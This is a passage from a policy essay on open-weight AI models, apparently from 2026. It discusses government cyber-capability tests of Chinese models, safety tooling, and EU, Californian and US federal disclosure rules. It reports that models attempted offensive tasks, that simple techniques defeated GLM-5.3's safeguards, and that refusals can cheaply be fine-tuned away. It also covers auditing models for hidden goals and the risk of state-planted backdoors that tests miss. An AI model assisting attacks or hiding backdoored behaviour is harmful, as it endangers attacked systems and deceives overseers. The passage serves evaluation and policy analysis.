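Government testers have also examined how well some Chinese open-weight models carry out cyberattacks, and whether safeguards stop them from doing so. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared four days before Moonshot published the model's weights. The British and American institutes found K3 well behind the best American models and ahead of GLM-5.2. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive tasks. The institutes ran only a selection of tests because of how the model was hosted, and they call the results preliminary.

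In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused to carry out practical attack tasks that contained no malicious wording.

Moonshot probably put some work into K3's safeguards, although its model card omits safety. Agarwal's audit found that K3's weights refuse most unsafe prompts and few harmless ones, a balance that usually takes some effort. CAISI notes that Zhipu published no results on GLM-5.2's safeguards, which may point to a lack of effort. Perhaps both companies trained their models to refuse in conversation and neglected longer tasks. They may also have allowed such tasks on purpose, because people who defend computer systems need the same help, as Hugging Face did after the July break-in. If Zhipu did distil GLM-5.2 from American models, the model could have inherited some refusals and lost others. A legal duty explains little, since a law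 that required these safeguards should have produced stronger ones.

Internal test results would separate neglect from choice, because they would show whether the vendor knew how readily its model assists an attack.

Zhipu took more visible care over GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen of Reuters report that the company first released the model to selected partners and delayed the weights for safety reasons. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as the reason for a delay. Zhipu's listed protections included screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. Only the effects of the training are likely to be present in the weights people download.

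On 29 September Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, in which Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques usually defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards in simulated tests but never defeated Claude's. They concluded that Zhipu had released the model without meaningful safeguards.

Anthropic sells a competing model and had been asking the US government to act against Chinese distillation. The comparison also favours Claude, which runs behind filters on Anthropic's servers, because a vendor can't enforce filters on someone else's computer. Still, anyone with enough hardware can repeat the attacks on GLM-5.3, and CAISI had published its own assessment twelve days earlier. Fasano and colleagues also acknowledged that the model's abilities could help defenders. Their tests are decent evidence that the safeguards were weak. But Zhipu had delayed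 releasing the weights, to its own disadvantage, so the tests are poor evidence that it didn't care.

CAISI has a stake of its own. It belongs to the US Department of Commerce, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the DeepSeek study as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". The study's key findings include a measure of Chinese state narratives but no equivalent for American ones. However, CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese models, which it could have left out if it only wanted to discredit them. It reported that GLM-5.2 was probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models, and that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests.

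### What auditing and interpretability can add

Some researchers try to find out what a model has learned but does not reveal in its answers. They usually test their methods on models in which they have planted a hidden goal or a secret, so they know what there is to find. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) proposes using censored Chinese models instead, because their censorship was not added for an experiment.

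This work could help separate the five explanations. If a model denies that an event took place but a researcher gets it to describe the event accurately, the model must have learned the facts. A gap in its training text then can't be the cause of the denial, and later training probably suppressed what it learned. The paper also cites research in which refusals that match the party's line persisted in "decensored" models, which people had modified to answer freely, so tests of a modified copy may still reflect the original vendor's training.

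*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), an interpretability paper, compares the internal activity of different models to find patterns that one has and another lacks. In Qwen3 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, it found a pattern that seemed to correspond to alignment with the Chinese government. The researchers strengthened or weakened the pattern in 17 steps while the model answered 30 neutrally worded questions on subjects such as Tiananmen Square and Taiwan. Claude Opus 4.1 graded the answers for censorship and for agreement with official positions.

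If the answers shift as the pattern gets stronger, the pattern helps cause the slant, and the slant is in the weights rather than in a filter. But the experiment can't show whether the model acquired the pattern from training on state newspapers, from another model's answers, or from examples that the vendor's staff wrote to satisfy a regulator.

Comparing a model at different stages of training gives more direct evidence of the vendor's decisions. If a base model discusses Tiananmen Square freely and the finished assistant refuses, the vendor's later training introduced the refusal, whether or not anyone intended it. Outsiders can make this comparison when the vendor also publishes the base model, and they can learn more when it releases training data and snapshots, as Ai2 does for Olmo. Casper and colleagues argue that managing the risks of open-weight models requires openness about methods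 and evaluations as well as weights.

The most informative experiment on R1's insecure code would be to repeat the later training without political examples and then rerun CrowdStrike's prompts. Only DeepSeek could do this, because it published R1's weights but not the training examples.

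## How disclosure rules for open models are argued

A government could require DeepSeek to publish those training examples, or at least describe them. Hardly anyone proposes going that far, but the European Union, California and the US federal government now demand some disclosure from companies that supply AI models. People disagree about how much the public can already learn from open weights, and about which vendors should have to disclose more.

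### Lighter duties for open models

Supporters of lighter disclosure duties for open models argue that anyone can inspect and test such a model, so the public depends less on the vendor's account of it. They also argue that open models help researchers and small companies, who would lose out if paperwork discouraged vendors from releasing them. The EU accepts both arguments in the preamble to its AI Act. In its guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2025) quotes the preamble's statement that open-source models "should be considered to ensure high levels of transparency and openness" if their vendors publish the parameters and information about the architecture and use.

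The first premise holds much better for a model's behaviour than for its vendor's intentions. CrowdStrike could measure R1's insecure code because it had the weights, but it couldn't establish the cause. Open vendors also don't disclose much more than closed ones, since their lead in the transparency index nearly vanishes when IBM is left out. The Commission accepts in its guidelines that an open-source release may reveal little about the training data or compliance with copyright law, which is why the Act's duties on both still apply to open-source models.

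The second premise is stronger, because a duty that would take a lawyer at Alibaba a week to meet might stop a university group from publishing at all. But it supports exempting only small vendors, and many open vendors are large.

### The Open Source Initiative's objection

The Open Source Initiative agrees that open weights are better than closed models, because users can run an open-weight model on their own hardware, choose who hosts it and fine-tune it without handing over their data. But the group argues that someone who wants to know why a model gave an answer, or whether to trust it, also needs the code and data information required by its definition of open source AI. If that is right, a vendor that publishes only weights hasn't earned a privilege meant for open source.

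The best reply is that training data often doesn't show what a developer intended. Suppose Tallis published every web page it had used. Researchers might trace a slanted answer about a disputed border to a few state newspapers, but they still wouldn't know whether anyone at Tallis had noticed the slant and left it in. They would learn more from the examples used in the later stage of training, because staff choose or write those. A strict test might also achieve little. None of the sixteen releases in Mozilla's survey met the definition, and a vendor that expects to fail has no reason to disclose slightly more.

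*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) considers a model's data, code and weights separately, along with the documentation, licence and safeguards for each, instead of applying a single test of openness. The framework came out of a meeting of more than 40 specialists. It recognises that a vendor can be open about some of these items and closed about others. A regulator could then ask for the item it needs, such as the later training examples if it wants to understand a model's refusals. But a law that grants an exemption still has to set a threshold, and vendors can tailor their releases to meet it.

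### The same minimum from every vendor

Chae and colleagues propose that every open-weight vendor provide a basic set of documents, whatever the size of its model. They argue that companies building on a model can't judge its risks without knowing where its behaviour came from, and that even vendors of popular models currently decide for themselves what to disclose.

The first is a **safety card** to go with the model card. The vendor would name the models that influenced its own through distillation, synthetic data or automated feedback, explain how it trained the model to behave as it does, and say which safety tests it ran. The card should describe the failures testers saw and the conditions under which the safeguards broke down, not just give general warnings. Test scores are optional. Chae and colleagues consider a model's ancestry more important, since a reader can't interpret its safety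 without knowing which other systems shaped it.

The second part is a standard acceptable use policy, so that a company using five models doesn't have to compare five lists of forbidden uses.

The third is a licence based on Apache 2.0 but rewritten for models. It would cover outputs as well as weights, settle whether people may use the outputs to train other models, and include a section on data. The use policy would become part of the licence, which would avoid the conflict that weakens Alibaba's policy for Qwen. The model card would replace the copyright notice. People who pass on Apache-licensed work have to keep its notices, so they would presumably have to include the card with every copy.

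For Tallis-70B, such a card might disclose that the model learned its refusals from a competitor's outputs, and that it helped with malware in 12% of tests that used role-play. This would be far more useful than the warning "may generate harmful content". It would partly cover intended behaviour and give readers some of the facts behind the accepted risk, but it wouldn't explain why Tallis's management thought 12% was tolerable.

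The licence is the weakest part of the proposal. The Open Source Initiative wouldn't approve it because it would forbid certain uses, and many developers prefer licences they already know. European law is more flexible. The Commission's guidelines allow an open-source licence to contain safety terms if they are proportionate to a significant risk and don't single out particular users. A vendor that banned only weapons development might therefore keep its exemption in Europe while losing the open-source label elsewhere.

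Chae and colleagues present all this as self-regulation and warn that without it lawmakers may impose heavier regulation. They don't expect vendors to sue many people, so they rely more on sites such as Hugging Face, which could make users acknowledge the safety card before a download, give well-documented models more prominence and remove models that people repeatedly misuse. That is plausible for the most visible models, though a vendor that dislikes the rules can publish elsewhere, as Mistral did with Mixtral.

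### Duties that depend on capability

Others would base disclosure rules on how capable a model is, whether or not its weights are open. A weak model can do little harm even if its vendor documents it badly, so the public gains most from disclosure about the strongest models. Such rules would also spare most small developers. Dario Amodei's proposal for compulsory tests takes this approach.

Legislators usually measure capability by training compute, the number of calculations that went into training. A vendor can estimate this before it starts, whereas it can't know test scores until it has a model to test. A common rule of thumb is six calculations per parameter for each token of training text. If Tallis trained its 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, the total would be

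6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴

The EU presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Tallis-70B would fall below that threshold, but would exceed it if trained on twice as much text. California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations.

The obvious reply is that compute is a poor measure of danger. A vendor can get much of a stronger model's ability with less computing by distilling from it. Under the Commission's guidelines, the vendor has to count the computing used to generate any private training data, but not the computing used to train the stronger model. Developers also keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing.

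The EU's underlying standard creates another problem for open weights because it compares models with each other. A model belongs in the top class if it matches or exceeds "the most advanced models", and the Commission expects that level to rise over time. A vendor whose model is above the compute threshold can try to show that it isn't among the most advanced, and Raschka estimates that even the best open-weight models are months behind. But such a model could help an attacker just as much after closed competitors improve.

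The Commission doesn't let a vendor avoid the classification by citing its safeguards. That argument would be weak for open vendors anyway, because anyone with the weights could remove the safeguards.

### What the EU requires

The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine vendors up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models already on the EU market when the duties began, such as Kimi K2, vendors have until August 2027 to comply. OpenAI gets no extra time for gpt-oss, which it released three days after the duties began.

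Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendments postpone many duties for high-risk AI systems. They don't seem to have touched the main disclosure duties for models, because the European Commission's *Article 53*, a copy of the law as it stood on 27 July, marks no changes there. Under that article a vendor must:

1. write technical documentation, including the training process and test results, and give it to regulators on request
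2. give companies that build on the model the information they need to understand its abilities and limits
3. adopt a policy for complying with copyright law
4. publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Vendors of open-source models escape the first two duties unless the model poses "systemic risk", the legal term for the top class.

The exemption lifts the legal requirements that come closest to covering a model's intended behaviour. Annex XI, as copied on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the technical documentation to cover the key design choices, the reasons for them and "what the model is designed to optimise for". The European Commission's *Annex XII* requires the information for builders to include the tasks the vendor intends the model to perform and its acceptable use policy. An exempt vendor need not write either document. In exchange, it must publish information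 about use, but the Commission's minimum is the kinds of input and output, the model's capabilities and limitations, and the technical means of building it into a product. A vendor can meet this minimum without mentioning what the model refuses to do.

Many well-known open-weight models don't qualify for the exemption. The licence must let anyone use, change and pass on the model, and the Commission says that requiring an extra licence above a certain number of users, for example, disqualifies a model. On that reading, Inkling's Apache licence meets the requirement, but Llama 4's licence doesn't, and neither does Kimi K3's, which requires the largest hosts to make a separate agreement with Moonshot.

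The vendor also can't charge for the model, and making people use it on the vendor's own website and showing them advertisements there counts as charging. The vendor may sell optional services, so a company that gives away a model in order to rent out servers qualifies as easily as a charity does. Qualifying for the exemption therefore doesn't show why a vendor released its model.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists further duties for vendors of systemic-risk models. They must test the model as an attacker would, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. Protection against theft makes little sense for weights that anyone may download. The Commission can also order a vendor to recall a model from the market, but that won't remove the copies from people's computers.

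A vendor can show that it meets these duties by signing a code of practice. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, explains that signatories have to describe in their reports how the model is meant to behave. They must cover the principles it should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, and the topics it should refuse. This is the closest the three sets of rules come to requiring a model spec. But it applies only to the top class of models, and the full reports go to the EU's AI Office, so someone who downloads the weights may never see one.

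### Vendors outside the EU

A company in Beijing or San Francisco that puts its weights on Hugging Face, where Europeans can download them, has placed the model on the EU market. The company is the responsible provider and Hugging Face is only the host, even if the company has no office in Europe and charges nothing.

The open-source exemption also affects enforcement. Foreign vendors must normally appoint a representative in the EU, but exempt vendors need not. The Commission could still fine such a company, but would have difficulty collecting the money if the company had no business in the EU. Companies that build on a model can report breaches through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). If the model is exempt, its vendor had no duty to explain the model to them, so they can complain only about the duties that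 remain.

A vendor can also explicitly forbid the use of its model in the EU. A European company that builds the model into a product anyway becomes the provider and takes on the vendor's duties. It would have trouble fulfilling them because it doesn't know how the vendor trained the model.

People who modify a model rarely take on these duties. Under the Commission's rough test, they do so only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For Tallis-70B that would be about 2 × 10²⁴ calculations, and removing its refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

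### California and federal buyers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of open or closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. When they release such a model, they must publish its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, and what thresholds they use. With each new model, these larger developers must summarise their risk assessment and disclose how much outsiders were involved in it. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

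Of the rules discussed here, SB 53 most directly addresses the risk a company accepts. Readers can compare the thresholds the company published in advance with the assessment that came with the model. Thinking Machines' July statement had no such threshold. But SB 53 covers only catastrophes, so a company could comply fully without mentioning flattery, political slant or bad medical advice. Its text doesn't exempt foreign developers, but it is unclear whether California could enforce it against one that only uploads weights from abroad.

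The federal rules concern what the government buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that directs agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Under the order, developers shouldn't intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor can meet the neutrality requirement by being open about such judgments, for instance by disclosing its hidden instructions, model spec or test results.

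The Office of Management and Budget turned the order into purchasing guidance that December and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their procedures. Agencies must ask vendors for at least an acceptable use policy, a model card or similar document, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. They can also ask how the vendor's later training, filters and hidden instructions affect what the model says. A foreign vendor that only uploads weights has no contract with the government, so it doesn't have to provide any of this. If an American contractor sold an agency a service built on those weights, the contractor would have to provide the information, which it might not have.

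| Rule | Motive | Intended behaviour | Accepted risk | Foreign vendor that only uploads weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, exempt open-source models | No | Barely | No | Covered, without a representative in the EU |
| EU, other general-purpose models | No | Partly, for regulators and builders | Test results, for regulators | Covered |
| EU, systemic-risk models | No | Yes, for signatories of the code | Yes, mainly for regulators | Covered |
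| California's SB 53 | No | Intended uses and restrictions | Catastrophic risks, in public | Not exempt, but hard to reach |
| US federal purchasing | No | Political leanings | Hardly | Only through a contractor |

None of these rules requires a vendor to say why it released its weights. That is probably sensible, because vendors would respond with the kind of general pledge that nearly every company is happy to publish, and a regulator could not prove such a pledge false.

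### Cost and box-ticking

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued in 2011 that mandatory disclosure usually fails. Consumers don't read privacy notices, while companies pay to write them, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. Chae and colleagues reply that most readers of model cards are engineers and companies, who can use the information. They accept that a long form can obscure the important facts, so they want a short one.

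The items also differ greatly in the time and money they require. A university group knows which models it distilled from and can list them in a minute. Fine-tuning a model the way a determined attacker would, and paying outsiders to check the result, could cost more than the group spent on training. It makes sense to require the list from everyone and the attack tests only from vendors of very capable models, which is roughly how the third and fourth proposals would fit together. Chae and colleagues similarly suggest duties that grow stricter as models become more capable.

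Box-ticking is harder to prevent. Once a document is compulsory, having one no longer distinguishes careful vendors from careless ones, so outsiders have to judge the contents. GovAI suggests that a regulator could judge a model spec by comparing it with the company's advertisements, safety framework and choice of tests. If Tallis advertised its model as a companion for lonely people and tested it for emotional dependence, but its spec mentioned neither, the regulator would have good reason to think the spec was incomplete, without having to guess what Tallis's staff were thinking.

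### Documents that help offenders

Disclosure can also help people who want to misuse a model. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) raise this problem in *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, which concerns models that can produce images of child sexual abuse. If model cards describe child-safety measures, responsible companies can choose well-protected models, but offenders can use the same information to find unprotected ones. If the weights are open, the vendor can't fix the weakness after an offender has found it.

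Kale and colleagues checked the public documents of 14 popular image and video generators. Nine had a model card or similar document, and only two, both versions of OpenAI's Sora, discussed child sexual abuse material. The cards for open-weight models such as SDXL and DeepSeek's Janus covered none of the child-safety topics in the audit. Kale and colleagues warn that a developer may have safeguards that it doesn't document. It may also have no test results to publish, because producing child sexual abuse material is illegal in the United States even for testing. Some developers test on harmless stand-ins, and others avoid the subject.

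The danger is real, but it doesn't justify general silence. Offenders already share advice on which models to use, so secrecy probably hinders them less than it hinders a school choosing software. Kale and colleagues themselves want the law to require developers to disclose whether they filtered such material out of their training data. They add that without clear standards companies will answer vaguely, and that disclosure does little if a model with no safeguards can still be sold.

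One compromise is to publish which protections exist but share the details of their failures only with regulators and vetted researchers. The EU already handles technical documentation this way, and the Commission must keep it confidential. The drawback is that the public must trust the regulator to read the documentation.

### Governments and opinions

The federal purchasing rules raise a different worry, which is that a government that asks how a vendor set its model's political leanings may go on to reward the leanings it likes. The executive order gives some grounds for this worry because its title names the opinions the administration objects to. A vendor that wants federal contracts could write a neutral-sounding spec and then train its model to please the current administration, though the next one might want the opposite.

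Supporters can answer that all buyers choose what to buy, and that vendors remain free to sell anything to everyone else. Vendors can also comply with the order through disclosure, which makes it far milder than China's requirement that AI services uphold "core socialist values". This answer is reasonable as long as agencies require only disclosure. The rule would become a test of opinion if a vendor openly described its model's leanings and lost the contract because of them.

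A legislature could reduce this danger by requiring vendors to disclose the instructions they gave the people who rated political answers, and how the model scored on a published set of questions. Readers could then judge the model's neutrality themselves, without the government having to define it.

### Opening only as far as the law rewards

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) models what happens when a law rewards vendors for meeting its definition of open source. A vendor chooses a level of openness from 0 (fully closed) to 1 (fully open). A second company then fine-tunes the product, and the two share the income. If the vendor's openness is below the legal threshold, it pays a penalty, which represents the cost of the duties that open-source vendors are exempt from.

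Greater openness costs the vendor income from access and adds the expense of documenting and releasing the model. It also brings some reputation and saves on hosting. The vendor meets the threshold only if the penalty is larger than the net loss:

**penalty > threshold × (lost income + release costs − reputation − savings on hosting)**

The amounts in brackets are those for going from fully closed to fully open. The following figures apply the paper's formulas to a fairly good model, with the income split held at half for simplicity:

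| Threshold | Penalty | Vendor's gain if closed | Vendor's gain if it meets the threshold | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.24 | Opens to exactly 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.09 | −0.28 | Stays closed and pays |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.11 | −0.28 | Withdraws the model |

With no rule, this vendor would stay closed and gain 0.49. Under a modest threshold, it would open up, but only as much as the law requires. If the threshold is too high, the rule costs the vendor money and the public learns nothing more. If the penalty is also high, the public loses access to the model.

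The effect of a disclosure rule also depends on how good the model is. A rule can leave both the vendor and the company that fine-tunes the model better off when the model is weak, because openness attracts improvements that neither would otherwise have benefited from. With a strong model, the fine-tuning company gains at the vendor's expense.

In Europe the "penalty" for missing the exemption is mostly the cost of two sets of documents and a representative. That cost is small compared with the income from a leading closed model, so the exemption is unlikely to make OpenAI publish its best weights. It is more likely to influence vendors that already release weights and could qualify by deleting a clause from their licence. These vendors would have little legal reason to publish more than the required minimum, which doesn't include how a model is intended to behave. If the EU added a short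 safety card to the conditions, some vendors would probably write one to keep the exemption.

The model reduces openness to one number, so it can't distinguish a vendor that publishes its data from one that publishes its reasons. It also leaves out competition between vendors and mostly treats openness as good, without counting the harm a dangerous AI model could do. The openness trap that Xu and colleagues describe arises from competition and is another reason to set the threshold carefully.

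### Judging a model by its origin

Some American politicians would rather regulate models by country of origin. In July, members of the Trump administration considered restrictions of this kind on Chinese open-weight models. A law that barred these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure would need a good reason, because it would make American companies give up models they choose for being cheap and easy to customise.

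The argument for judging models by origin is that disclosure can't settle the most serious doubts. If a government had ordered a vendor to plant a backdoor, the vendor wouldn't mention it on a safety card, and ordinary tests would almost certainly miss it. Someone buying software for a power station may reasonably refuse to take that chance, however small.

The vendor's nationality, however, is a poor guide to what a model contains. Thinking Machines is American, but it used data from the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 to train Inkling. Most of the large open models released in the United States in the first seven months of 2026 were modified Chinese ones. A rule based on the nationality of the last company to handle a model would miss many of these, but requiring vendors to name a model's ancestors would reveal them. A company that runs the weights on its own servers also doesn't have to send its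 data to China, which removes one of the usual worries about Chinese software.

An outright ban would also weaken the incentive to disclose. If American buyers must reject every Chinese model, Zhipu gains nothing from them by delaying a release for safety reasons or publishing its test results. A law limited to federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure would do less damage, and it is defensible for the infrastructure. For a company choosing a model to sort restaurant reviews, independent test results and a list of the earlier models each one was built from would be a much better guide than the developer's country.

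The government could also encourage American alternatives, and the Open Source Initiative has backed calls for the United States to develop more open models. But an American vendor can publish weights with as little explanation as a Chinese one. Neither the EU's exemption nor SB 53 would require a small American vendor to explain what its model should refuse.
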